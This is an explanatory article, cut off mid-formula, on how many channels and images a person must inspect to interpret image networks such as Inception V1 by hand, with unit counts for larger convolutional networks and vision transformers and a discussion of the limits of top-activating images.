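# How many units and images must be inspected to interpret an image network by hand: Inception V1 and larger models

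## How a person inspects a unit in an image network

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "Siberian husky" or "traffic light". Training sets the program's rules, rather than people writing them by hand, by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores are mostly right on a large set of labeled pictures. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network works, so interpretability research tries to find one. One of its methods comes from visual neuroscience, where experimenters show an animal many pictures and record which ones make a given cell fire. In a network, a researcher picks one internal part, finds the images that activate it most strongly, and works out from them what the part detects. Networks have thousands of such parts, so how much of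 a network a person can interpret this way depends partly on the number of parts multiplied by the number of images inspected for each.

### Channels, neurons and activations

Most of the computation in a network of this kind happens in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* gives a small example. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, with four black columns (value 0) in the middle and white columns (value 1) on either side. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, next to each other, so at each position it computes the left pixel minus the right one. The output is a grid 6 high and 7 wide, with a column of 1s where white changes to black, a column of −1s where black changes to white,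 and 0s everywhere else. Turning the image on its side makes the whole output 0, because this filter detects only vertical edges.

That output grid, which holds one filter's output at every position, is a channel. Each entry in the grid is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. The example therefore has one channel of 42 neurons, which all use the same two weights to detect the same thing in different places. Many papers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, which causes problems only when counting. "Unit" is the neutral word for whatever a person inspects as a single item.

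Real filters are learned, but learning can produce nearly the same filter as the example. In the same chapter, ten rounds of adjustment turned random weights into a filter very close to 1 and −1. Real networks also stack layers. A filter in the second layer takes all of the first layer's channels as input, instead of pixels. It can respond to an arrangement of edges, and each of its neurons depends on a wider patch of the image. Between layers, most networks also replace every negative activation with zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU), which would turn the column of −1s in the example into zeros.

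### Inception V1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced Inception V1 under the name GoogLeNet, as an entry in that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest. It won the classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning the right category was missing from its five best guesses on about one image in fifteen. That result came from averaging the predictions of seven copies of the network over 144 crops of each image. A single copy using one crop per image had an error of 10.07%.

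The contest also supplied the training data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 images in each. Of these categories, 120 are dog breeds, which is why anyone browsing the network's units sees many snouts and ears.

The network begins with a few ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine inception modules and a last stage that averages each channel over all its positions and turns the averages into 1,000 scores. The textbook chapter *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* describes a module as four branches that work in parallel on the same input. One branch applies 1×1 filters, another 3×3 filters, and another 5×5 filters. The fourth takes the largest value in each 3×3 neighborhood and then applies its own 1×1 filters. The module stacks the channels from all four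 branches into one output, so the first module outputs 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels. Interpretability researchers label the module outputs mixed3a to mixed5b. The number of channels grows with depth, while the grid of positions shrinks from 28×28 to 7×7. A channel in mixed4d, about two thirds of the way through the network, covers a 14×14 grid and so contains 196 neurons.

Inception V1 became the standard subject mostly because so many people had already worked on it, since accuracy is no reason to study a network from 2014 today. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published a picture for every channel in the nine modules. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* mapped millions of the network's activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took their examples from Inception V1 and credited Mordvintsev's early explorations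 with making their work possible. OpenAI then included the network in Microscope, a public collection of visualizations for a handful of vision networks, which it compared to the model organisms of biology. With such a collection, one researcher can propose that channel 447 of mixed4c is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer below, and another can look up all three and disagree. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope also joked about which of the "five versions of InceptionV1" people were discussing. The version matters because a channel number means something only for one particular set of trained weights.

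Researchers still use Inception V1 as a standard example. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes the network as well studied. In November 2026, *ESSI* (2026) used its early layers as the example of hidden units that turned out to be readable, but called them a lucky exception. This is a reason to be somewhat careful when applying lessons from Inception V1 to other networks.

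### Looking at one channel

In *Learned Features*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar uses channel 484 of mixed4d as an example, loosely calling it a neuron. Suppose nobody has looked at it yet.

The obvious first step is to run the training images through the network, record how strongly the channel responds to each, and look at the few with the strongest responses. These top-activating images are real photographs, so they are easy to understand, but things in photographs tend to occur together. Molnar points out that if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both together. The search also takes a lot of computation, and the dataset may not contain a picture that shows what the channel responds to, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*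 (2026) notes.

Feature visualization gets around the tennis ball by making an image from scratch. The weights stay fixed, and the image itself becomes the thing to adjust. For a channel, the goal is

$$\text{img}^* = \arg\max_{\text{img}} \sum_{x,y} h_{n,x,y,z}(\text{img})$$

where *h* is the activation of the neuron at position (*x*, *y*) in channel *z* of layer *n*. In words: of all possible images, find the one for which the channel's activations, added up over every position, are largest. For channel 484 and an image of the usual size, the sum has 196 terms. Maximizing a single neuron instead means dropping the sum and keeping one position. The channel version tends to fill the picture with repeats of the pattern, while the neuron version tends to show it once.

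Nobody can search all possible images, so the method climbs. It starts from random noise, computes for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the sum, nudges all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the general form of the step, which for a channel becomes

$$\text{img} \leftarrow \text{img} + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial\, \text{img}} \sum_{x,y} h_{n,x,y,z}(\text{img})$$

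with η setting the size of the nudge. The climb ends on a local peak, which need not be the highest one, so a different starting point can give a different picture.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that, without further constraints, this procedure fills the image with fine, high-frequency static that excites the channel strongly but resembles nothing a camera would record. To prevent this, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees before each of 2,560 steps. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image is changed this way, but a wheel remains recognizable. They also rewrote the image in terms of spatial frequencies and uncorrelated colors, so that the procedure no longer favored static. Other researchers penalize differences between neighboring pixels, or use a second network trained to model what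 photographs look like.

The more strongly any of these constraints pushes toward natural-looking pictures, the harder it is to know which parts of the result come from the channel and which from the constraint. With a strong enough push, the dog and the tennis ball appear together again in the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes hand-designed constraints in general for the same reason, and finds that recent methods built on text-guided image generators lose information when they turn an image into a text prompt.

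For channel 484, the synthesized image shows wheels. The next step is to optimize in the opposite direction, looking for the image that makes the sum as negative as possible. This has to use the activations before the ReLU, since none are negative after it. The resulting image shows something that seems to have eyes. Molnar remarks that these are very different features for one unit, and takes the negative image as a sign that negative activations are linked to concepts too. They may well be, but the layers above receive only a zero from this channel whether its value was slightly or extremely negative. The eyes are probably better read as evidence against a wheel than as a second feature that the channel detects. The last images to inspect are the training images with the most negative activations, from the bottom of the sorted list.

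A person now has a small collection of pictures and a hypothesis, "this channel detects wheels". Everything in the synthesized image is there because it raised the activation, so the wheels in it help cause the response rather than just appearing alongside the cause. The dataset images show what activates the channel in practice, including anything the synthesized image missed. Olah and colleagues consider the two together already quite a strong argument for the hypothesis.

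A single synthesized image can mislead a person about what a unit detects. The image for channel 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward-curving edges, and a person who saw only this image would probably guess that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesized several images together, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences among them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The images mostly shared the texture of fur. The dataset images were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with roughly the color and texture of a dog.

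Sometimes no single hypothesis explains what a unit responds to. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues examined whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not. They call such a unit polysemantic, and an accurate description of it has to list the different things it responds to. How often a person has trouble interpreting units depends a good deal on the layer's depth. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the pictures for mixed3a are all textures, those for mixed4c include palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes, and those for mixed5b are "mostly nonsensical collages".

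A person can also gather evidence beyond pictures. For a family of units in mixed3b that seemed to detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at controlled angles and rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and its neighbor in the family started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the units detected curves, and checked which later units used the result. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Even these tests could not rule out a response to some rare second stimulus. They also take far more work than anyone could do for every channel, and people usually inspect only the pictures.

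### The argument that there are too many pictures

Molnar says one disadvantage of feature visualization is that there are too many units to look at. This argument rests on four premises, not all of them stated.

1. The channel is the thing to inspect. Single neurons would give the most detail, but a network can contain millions of them. Molnar also sets aside arbitrary weighted combinations of channels, on the strength of Network Dissection, a method by Bau, Zhou and colleagues that matches units against concepts labeled by people. In their experiments channels matched a concept more often than random combinations did.
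2. Each channel needs several images. A person should see the synthesized picture for the positive response and the one for the negative response, along with a few training images from each end of the sorted list.
3. A person must look at all of them. Molnar does not argue for this, but it is what makes a count of images on display into a measure of the burden.
4. The number grows with the model. This premise sits in the word "already": Inception V1, Molnar writes, already has over 5,000 channels.

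Inspecting Inception V1 therefore means displaying more than 50,000 images, and larger networks will require more. Molnar also worries that someone who had seen every picture would still not understand the network, because its channels interact in complex ways. The argument from numbers does not depend on this concern. Even if the pictures are worth looking at, there are too many for a person to get through.

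## How many units Inception V1 has, and how the number grows

There are three published figures for the number of units in Inception V1. Molnar gives over 5,000. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives roughly 7,000. Researchers who set out in 2020 to study the network one neuron at a time gave around 10,000. All three figures count channels, whether people call them channels, units or neurons. They differ mainly because people include different layers.

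### The nine module outputs

In Molnar's *Learned Features*, the channels come "from nine convolutional layers", meaning the outputs of the network's nine modules, mixed3a to mixed5b. The network has 57 convolutional layers in total, three at the start and six in each module. Counting only the module outputs is a convention in the field. *Summit* (2019), a paper on summarizing and visualizing what happens inside a network, follows earlier interpretability work in treating them as the primary layers.

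The table below uses the layer widths that Szegedy and colleagues published. The last column covers channels inside each module that don't appear in its output.

| Module output | Grid | Channels | Neurons (channels × positions) | Further channels inside the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 200,704 | 112 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 376,320 | 160 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 112 |
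| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 136 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 | 152 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 103,488 | 176 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 163,072 | 192 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 40,768 | 192 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 50,176 | 240 |
| Total | | 5,488 | 1,235,584 | 1,472 |

The exact count behind "over 5,000" is 5,488 channels, which makes 54,880 images at Molnar's rate of about ten per channel. Almost half of the channels are in the last three modules. Nearly a fifth are in mixed5b, where most of the synthesized images are collages that nobody can interpret.

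### The layers that this count leaves out

Three ordinary convolutional layers precede the first module, with 64, 64 and 192 channels, 320 in all. The first of these layers could be skipped because its filters work directly on pixels, so a person can view the weights themselves as small pictures. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel leave out the first convolutional layer of every network for this reason. However, *Deep Dream with TensorFlow*, a programming tutorial that visualizes channels of the same network, describes even first-layer weights as hard to interpret. Including or skipping the layer hardly affects the total, since it has only 64 filters.

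The 1,472 channels in the table's last column matter more. They belong to narrow layers that Szegedy and colleagues label "reduce", which save computation. In mixed4e, for example, the branch with 5×5 filters turns 528 incoming channels into 128 outgoing ones. Doing this directly would take 5 × 5 × 528 × 128 = 1,689,600 weights. Instead, 32 filters of size 1×1 first compress the 528 channels into 32, and the 5×5 filters work on those. The two steps need 16,896 + 102,400 = 119,296 weights, about a fourteenth as many.

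A complete inspection would have to include the reduce channels. Szegedy and colleagues put a ReLU after every reduce layer, so the compression and the larger filters after it don't combine into a single step, and the 32 channels in between are more than an intermediate result. Each reduce channel is a learned filter with its own activation, and a person can synthesize an image for it as for any other channel. The Deep Dream tutorial does this for channel 140 of a reduce layer in mixed4d. Szegedy and colleagues also remark that compressed information is harder to model, which suggests that reduce channels may be harder to interpret too.

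Inception V1 has 5,488 + 320 + 1,472 = 7,280 convolutional channels. This is probably the "roughly seven thousand" of Zimmermann and colleagues, although they give no breakdown. They collected 30 responses per unit and estimate that testing every unit would take more than 200,000 responses from people. At 30 responses each, 7,280 channels would need 218,400, which fits that estimate, while the module outputs alone would need only 164,640. However, the Inception V1 units they tested all came from the module outputs, so their results for this network describe those 5,488 channels and not the full seven thousand.

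A direct count of a released copy gives a slightly higher total. The Deep Dream tutorial includes code that adds up the channels in the network file, and the result is 59 convolutional layers with 7,548 channels. (The tutorial calls the network Inception-v3, but the layer names are those of Inception V1, and the reduce layer it visualizes has 144 channels, as in the 2014 paper.) The two additional layers are probably part of the auxiliary classifiers described below, with 128 channels each. That would bring the expected total to 7,536 and leave 12 channels unexplained.

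Copies of Inception V1 differ slightly, but not enough to change the workload noticeably. *Summit* reports a top-5 accuracy of 89.5% for its copy, while Szegedy and colleagues report an error equivalent to 89.93% accuracy for a single network on a single crop. In some copies, mixed4a has 508 channels instead of 512. This would make the unexplained difference 16 rather than 12, so at least one other layer would have to be wider than in the paper.

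### The figure of 10,000

No selection of convolutional layers adds up to 10,000 units. The researchers who gave this figure also count 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers, which is the sum of the three early layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, excluding the reduce layers inside the modules (64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480). Counting the same way through mixed5b gives only 5,808. Either the 10,000 includes units of another kind, or it is a very round number.

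The obvious candidates are the network's 1,000 class outputs, one for each ImageNet category, and the auxiliary classifiers. Training sends an error signal backward from the output, and Szegedy and colleagues were concerned that too little of it would reach the early layers of such a deep network. During training, they therefore attached two small side networks partway through, one at mixed4a and one at mixed4d, which predict the same 1,000 categories. Each side network has 128 channels, then 1,024 units with no spatial grid, then 1,000 class outputs, for a total of 4,304 units across the two.

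Szegedy and colleagues discard the side networks when they use the trained network to classify images. The copy that interpretability researchers use apparently still contains them, since the layer map in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* lists three sets of class outputs, softmax0 to softmax2. The possible totals are then:

| Units included | Total |
|---|---|
| All convolutional channels of the main network | 7,280 |
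| The same, with the 1,000 class outputs | 8,280 |
| The same, with the inner units of both side networks | 10,584 |
| The same, with the side networks' class outputs as well | 12,584 |
| Early layers, module outputs, class outputs and both side networks, but no reduce layers | 11,112 |

Several of these counts are close enough to be called "around 10,000", and no source identifies which one, if any, the figure is based on. A close match wouldn't prove much, because a count that nobody has a reason to use can also come close. For example, leaving out both the reduce layers and the main class outputs gives 10,112, which is closer than any count in the table.

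Someone inspecting the network can leave out the class outputs, which are already labelled, and the side networks, which contribute nothing when the network classifies an image. This narrows the range to between 5,488 and 7,280 units that need an explanation, depending on whether one counts the reduce layers and the three early layers.

### Counting every position

Counting single neurons instead of channels changes the total much more than any choice of which layers to include. The module outputs alone contain about 1.24 million neurons. The three early layers have only 320 channels but contain another 1.6 million neurons, because their grids have more positions. The first layer's grid is 112 × 112, which gives 12,544 neurons per channel. With the reduce layers, the main network has about 3.2 million neurons, so Molnar's remark that networks often contain millions of neurons applies even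 to this fairly small network.

Neurons are also more concentrated in the early modules than channels are. mixed3a and mixed3b have 13% of the channels in the module outputs but 47% of the neurons. Close to half of a random sample of neurons would therefore represent textures, curves and other early features, and the sample would repeatedly include the same channels at different positions.

All the neurons in a channel use the same weights, so inspecting a second one adds little. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of neurons in each convolutional layer, but the network's weights stay the same. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, like most people who do this work, therefore treat a channel as one unit and average its activation over all positions.

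### Larger convolutional networks

Molnar's fourth premise is that larger models have more units. Readers can check this for convolutional networks by adding up the layer widths in the published designs.

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, for a total of 1,376. VGG-16, which came second to Inception V1 in 2014, has thirteen convolutional layers: two with 64 channels, two with 128, three with 256 and six with 512, for a total of 4,224. Inception V1 has 7,280 channels, counted the same way.

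AlexNet and VGG-16, the two older designs, also end in fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole image and there is no grid of positions. Each network has 8,192 such units before its class outputs. With these included, AlexNet has 9,568 units and VGG-16 has 12,416, both more than Inception V1. Whether the number of units grew between 2012 and 2014 therefore depends on whether the count includes fully connected units or only channels.

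After 2014 the growth is clear under either definition. ResNet-50, from 2015, is still a common reference model. It begins with a layer of 64 channels, followed by 16 blocks in four stages. Each block has three convolutional layers:

- 3 blocks with 64, 64 and 256 channels, 1,152 in total
- 4 blocks with 128, 128 and 512 channels, 3,072 in total
- 6 blocks with 256, 256 and 1,024 channels, 9,216 in total
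- 3 blocks with 512, 512 and 2,048 channels, 9,216 in total

Four more layers, which adjust the width of the signal at the start of a new stage, add 3,840 channels. This brings the total to 26,560 channels, 3.6 times as many as in Inception V1.

As with Inception V1, a narrower count could include only the outputs of the 16 blocks, which correspond most closely to module outputs and have 15,104 channels. But a ResNet adds the input of each block to its output (a skip connection), so much of what a channel carries in one block is still there in the next. A person might reasonably inspect each channel once per stage instead of once per block, which reduces the count to 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840. The totals for this network therefore differ by a factor of seven, a wider spread than the three published figures for Inception V1. Comparing two networks makes little sense without saying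 which layers the counts include.

### What counts as a unit in a vision transformer

Many of the largest vision models since 2020 are vision transformers, which have hardly any convolutional layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks with the same structure. In each block, an attention step moves information between patches, and a feedforward step processes each patch separately, using the same weights. The feedforward step expands each list to a longer one, applies a nonlinear function similar to a ReLU, and compresses the result back to the original length.

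For the two vision transformers in their study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took units only from the feedforward layers. Both transformers use a design called ViT-B, which has 12 blocks and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers. The feedforward step in each block expands this list to 3,072 entries. An entry in the expanded list is the nearest thing to a channel, because it is one learned detector that the network applies at every patch. This gives 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 units. With patches 32 pixels wide, there are 50 positions (49 patches and one extra slot that collects information for the classification), so counting each unit separately at every position gives about 1.8 million neurons in the strict sense.

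Also counting the compressed lists and every linear layer in the attention step would give 82,944 units. There is no accepted rule for what to count. The case for inspecting single entries is weaker outside the expanded lists, because no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately there.

In 2020 OpenAI wrote that modern networks have "thousands of neurons (sometimes tens of thousands or more!)". ViT-22B, which Google researchers described in 2023, has 1,179,648 units of the kind described above, because each of its 48 blocks has a feedforward step that expands to 24,576 entries. Inspecting ten images per unit would mean looking at almost 12 million images, compared with 54,880 for the module outputs of Inception V1.

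### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

People usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, meaning the weights and other numbers that training adjusts. This number doesn't indicate how much there is to inspect.

| Network | Year | What is counted | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Convolutional channels | 1,376 | 61 million |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | Convolutional channels | 4,224 | 138 million |
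| Inception V1 | 2014 | Convolutional channels | 7,280 | 6.8 million |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | Convolutional channels | 26,560 | 26 million |
| ViT-B | 2020 | Expanded feedforward entries | 36,864 | 88 million |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | Expanded feedforward entries | 1,179,648 | 22 billion |

Inception V1 has five times as many channels as AlexNet and about a ninth of the parameters. (Szegedy and colleagues say a twelfth, but the parameter column in their own table adds up to 6.8 million.) The explanation is that a unit can have few or many incoming weights. In a convolutional layer with filters of size *k* × *k*, the number of weights is

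$$\text{weights} = k^2 \times C_{\text{in}} \times C_{\text{out}}$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ is the number of channels coming in and $C_{\text{out}}$ the number going out. Only $C_{\text{out}}$ adds to the number of units. A layer of 3×3 filters that takes in 256 channels and outputs 256 has 589,824 weights. If every layer in the network becomes twice as wide, this one takes in 512 channels and outputs 512, and it has 2,359,296 weights. The number of units has doubled and the number of weights has quadrupled. Szegedy and colleagues make the same point about computation, which grows with the square of the width, and designed the reduce layers partly to avoid it. Adding more layers of the same width is different, because units and weights then grow in the same proportion.

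ViT-22B is eight times as wide as ViT-B and four times as deep, so it has 8 × 4 = 32 times as many units. The number of weights should grow by a factor of 8 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the actual ratio of parameters is about 250. Estimating the work of inspection from the number of parameters would therefore overstate its growth roughly eightfold.

The square rule holds only when a network keeps its design and changes its width. Fully connected layers add more weights than the rule implies. AlexNet's first such layer connects 256 channels on a 6×6 grid to 4,096 units, which takes 37.7 million weights, more than half of the network's total. Reduce layers add units but lower the number of weights. In mixed4e, 32 additional channels save more than 1.5 million weights.

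ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 and the largest model in the 2023 study, has about 110,000 channels across all its layers. That is 15 times as many as Inception V1, with 13 times as many parameters. In each of its 36 blocks, one layer has filters that each take input from a single channel, so a unit there has only 49 weights. The other two layers have 1×1 filters. The parameter count grows roughly in line with the number of channels here only because the weights saved by these filters happen to offset those added by wider layers.

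### The average over 835 models

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, gives the largest published count. It scores how interpretable the units of 835 image models are. The models, almost all from one public software library, have more than 70 million units in total. That is an average of about 84,000 per model, or 15 times the module outputs of Inception V1. The models differ so much that this average is a poor guide to a typical one, since a few very large models can raise it a good deal.

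The survey leaves out the first and last layers of every model. It also leaves out units whose activation is practically constant, differing by less than 10⁻⁸ between the images that activate them most and least, because they have no behavior to interpret. Leaving out these constant units changes the average only slightly, since most models have few of them. Of the 835 models, 256 have none. Constant units make up more than 1% of the units in 89 models and more than 5% in 22.

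The survey's choice of which layers to count probably matters more. It counts the units of normalization layers as well as those of convolutional and linear layers. Normalization layers keep activations in a convenient range, and in many networks they come directly after each convolution. Including them would almost double the number of units in ResNet-50, from 26,560 to about 53,000. If most of the models were built this way, the average of 84,000 units would correspond to closer to 42,000 separate channels.

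The survey's rule for transformers is somewhat unclear. It says the units come from the linear layers in each attention head, following the earlier study, but that study took them from the feedforward layers. In ViT-B the two rules could give the same total, because the four linear layers of an attention step have 4 × 768 = 3,072 outputs per block, though the units would be different.

A survey that compares types of layers can reasonably count normalization layers separately, but a person looking at pictures would waste effort by inspecting them separately. In batch normalization, the most common type, the trained network multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. This keeps the ranking of images by how strongly they activate the channel, or reverses it if the multiplier is negative. Someone who inspected both the convolution and the normalization after it would therefore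 see the same photographs twice, at most with the top and bottom of the list swapped.

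## How many images one unit needs

The number of units is only one factor in the workload. The other is how many images a person looks at for each unit, which is largely a matter of choice. The ten images per channel in *Learned Features* are two synthesized ones, one for each sign, and four training images from each end of the sorted list:

$$\text{images} = \text{units} \times (\text{visualizations} + \text{examples}) = 5{,}488 \times (2 + 8) = 54{,}880$$

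Molnar introduces the fours with "let's say", and the argument doesn't depend on them. Adding or removing one image per unit changes the total by 5,488 images.

### Budgets that people have used

The best-documented image counts come from experiments with a forced-choice task, in which a person studies reference images for a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested channels from all nine modules of Inception V1 this way in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They usually showed participants nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. They chose nine because participants in a pilot preferred it to four. The reference images in a trial were either all synthesized or all photographs, so using both kinds takes 36 images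 per channel rather than 18.

Online collections also limit the number of images per unit. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page from a viewer for Inception V1, shows one synthesized image and the ten top-activating photographs, each with a crop of the region that mattered most, but nothing for the negative end. The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope* gives no number per unit, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that the collection held millions of images for nine networks. If those networks average around 10,000 channels, which is only a guess, two million images would come to about 22 per channel. Not all of the images are of single units, because the collection also includes DeepDream images, which exaggerate whatever a whole layer responds to (Synced, 2020).

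| Budget | Images per unit | Module outputs (5,488) | All convolutional channels (7,280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthesized image | 1 | 5,488 | 7,280 |
| Textbook | 2 + 8 = 10 | 54,880 | 72,800 |
| Online viewer | 1 + 10 = 11 | 60,368 | 80,080 |
| Forced-choice experiment, one kind of image | 18 | 98,784 | 131,040 |
| Online viewer, counting the crops | 1 + 20 = 21 | 115,248 | 152,880 |
| Forced-choice experiment, both kinds | 18 + 18 = 36 | 197,568 | 262,080 |

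The first image helps much more than the later ones. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single top-activating photograph, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With nine photographs from each end of the channel's activation range, they reached 91%. The first photograph therefore added 23 points, and the next seventeen together added 18. With synthesized images, going from one to eighteen raised accuracy only from about 65% to 72%. These figures are for test images at the extremes of the channel's range, and accuracy is lower on less extreme ones.

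Half of the textbook budget goes to images that activate the unit least, and there is now better evidence for including them. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) pasted a small patch into a corner of each of the 100 photographs that activate a channel most. In the last layer before VGG-19's classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch cut from the images that activate the channel least. The corresponding averages for ResNet-50 were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, and the effect was weaker in a vision transformer.

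So the content at the bottom of the list can suppress a channel, even in an image that contains what the channel detects. A list of top-activating images can't reveal this, because those images lack the suppressing content. Hesse and colleagues found that channels important for one dog breed often respond negatively to features of a similar breed, which helps the network tell the two apart. Many visual neurons in monkeys also fire less than usual in response to particular content. *Letting the neural code speak*, a 2026 study of such neurons, therefore keeps images from both ends of the list, on the grounds that the top alone would capture "only half of the encoding axis".

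### The machine's work and the person's work

The 54,880 images are the ones a person sees. Finding them is a separate job, and a much larger one. To know which photographs activate a channel most, a computer has to score every training image for that channel. With 1,281,167 training images, the number of channel-image pairs is

$$5{,}488 \times 1{,}281{,}167 \approx 7.03 \text{ billion}$$

This is less work than it sounds, because one run of the network on an image computes every channel. The computer goes through ImageNet once, running the network 1.28 million times. After each run, it averages each channel over its positions and compares the average with that channel's four highest and four lowest so far. Even storing all 7 billion averages, at four bytes each, would take only about 28 gigabytes.

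Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran the whole training set through each network to look for channels that never activate. They found none in Inception V1 and 156 in ResNet-50.

At eight photographs per channel, a person sees 43,904 of the 7 billion pairs, or about one in 160,000. Doubling the dataset would double the computer's search without changing the person's work. If the person looked at 18 photographs per channel instead of 8, they would have more than twice as many to inspect, but the search would take almost no extra computation.

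Each channel needs only two synthesized images, but making them all takes the computer longer than the whole search. At 2,560 steps per image, as in *Feature Visualization*, 10,976 images need about 28 million steps. Each step runs the network forward and then works backward to the pixels, although channels in the early modules need only part of the network. OpenAI says that visualizing networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. The images have to be made only once, since anyone can look at them after they are published.

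### What the top images leave out

Channel 379 of mixed3b detects curves at a particular orientation, but many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, which have a clear curve at that orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study of this channel and related ones by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, warns that someone looking only at the photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. Similarly, if every photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, a reader can't tell which of the two the channel detects. More photographs help only if some show one without the other. Suppose 90% of the photographs that strongly activate a channel show both a dog and a ball. If the top images are a random draw from these photographs, the chance that all of them show both is about 66% for four images and 39% for nine.

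Some of the images may also be near-copies of each other. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic units, ranks positions within images rather than whole images, and notes that several of the top positions can come from the same photograph, in which case a person would be looking at four pieces of one picture. Averaging over positions, as in the forced-choice experiments, prevents this by giving each photograph a single score, but two photographs of nearly the same scene can still both appear.

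A more serious problem is that a unit can respond to something different at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. A person who saw only the top four, nine or even fifteen images would probably just label it "snow". In the mixed4e channel that responds to cats and cars, both appear among the strongest images, so a person can at least see that something is odd.

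Lower activations would matter little if they had little effect on the network's output. To check, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the impact on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, combining the change in accuracy with the change in loss, a score that is higher the less probability the network gives to the right category. They then computed how much of a channel's total impact falls on the images that activate it most:

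$$\text{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

Here *N* is the number of images, $x_{(1)}$ is the image with the highest activation, $x_{(2)}$ is the image with the next highest, *I* is the impact on one image, and β is the fraction of images included. If every image had the same impact, TI(β) would equal β.

| Top images included | Share of all images | Share of the channel's impact |
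|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images have nearly nine times as much impact per image as the average, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the channel's total impact. Impact is spread more evenly across images in early layers, where the top half accounts for only 55% of it, compared with 85% in the last stage.

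This measure probably overstates the importance of ordinary images somewhat. It adds up absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes count in full even when half help the network and half hurt it. Still, the gap between 0.258% and anything close to a majority is too large for this to explain.

Top images also don't show what a unit ignores. If all of a channel's top images show dogs, the description "dog" fits them, but the channel may respond to only one breed and stay inactive for most photographs of dogs. For this reason, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object to the usual way of grading descriptions, in which people judge only whether a description fits the top images. A proper check has to include photographs of dogs that ranked far below the top images.

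### Sampling the whole range

The obvious remedy is to sample images from the whole range of activations. Gorton, for instance, shows photographs at several levels of activation next to the synthesized image for each feature. Four photographs at each of five levels, plus the two synthesized images, would make 22 images per channel and 120,736 in total for the module outputs of Inception V1.

How many photographs each level needs depends on how rare a response the person wants to catch. If a fraction *p* of the images at some level shows a second kind of content, the number of random images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

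$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

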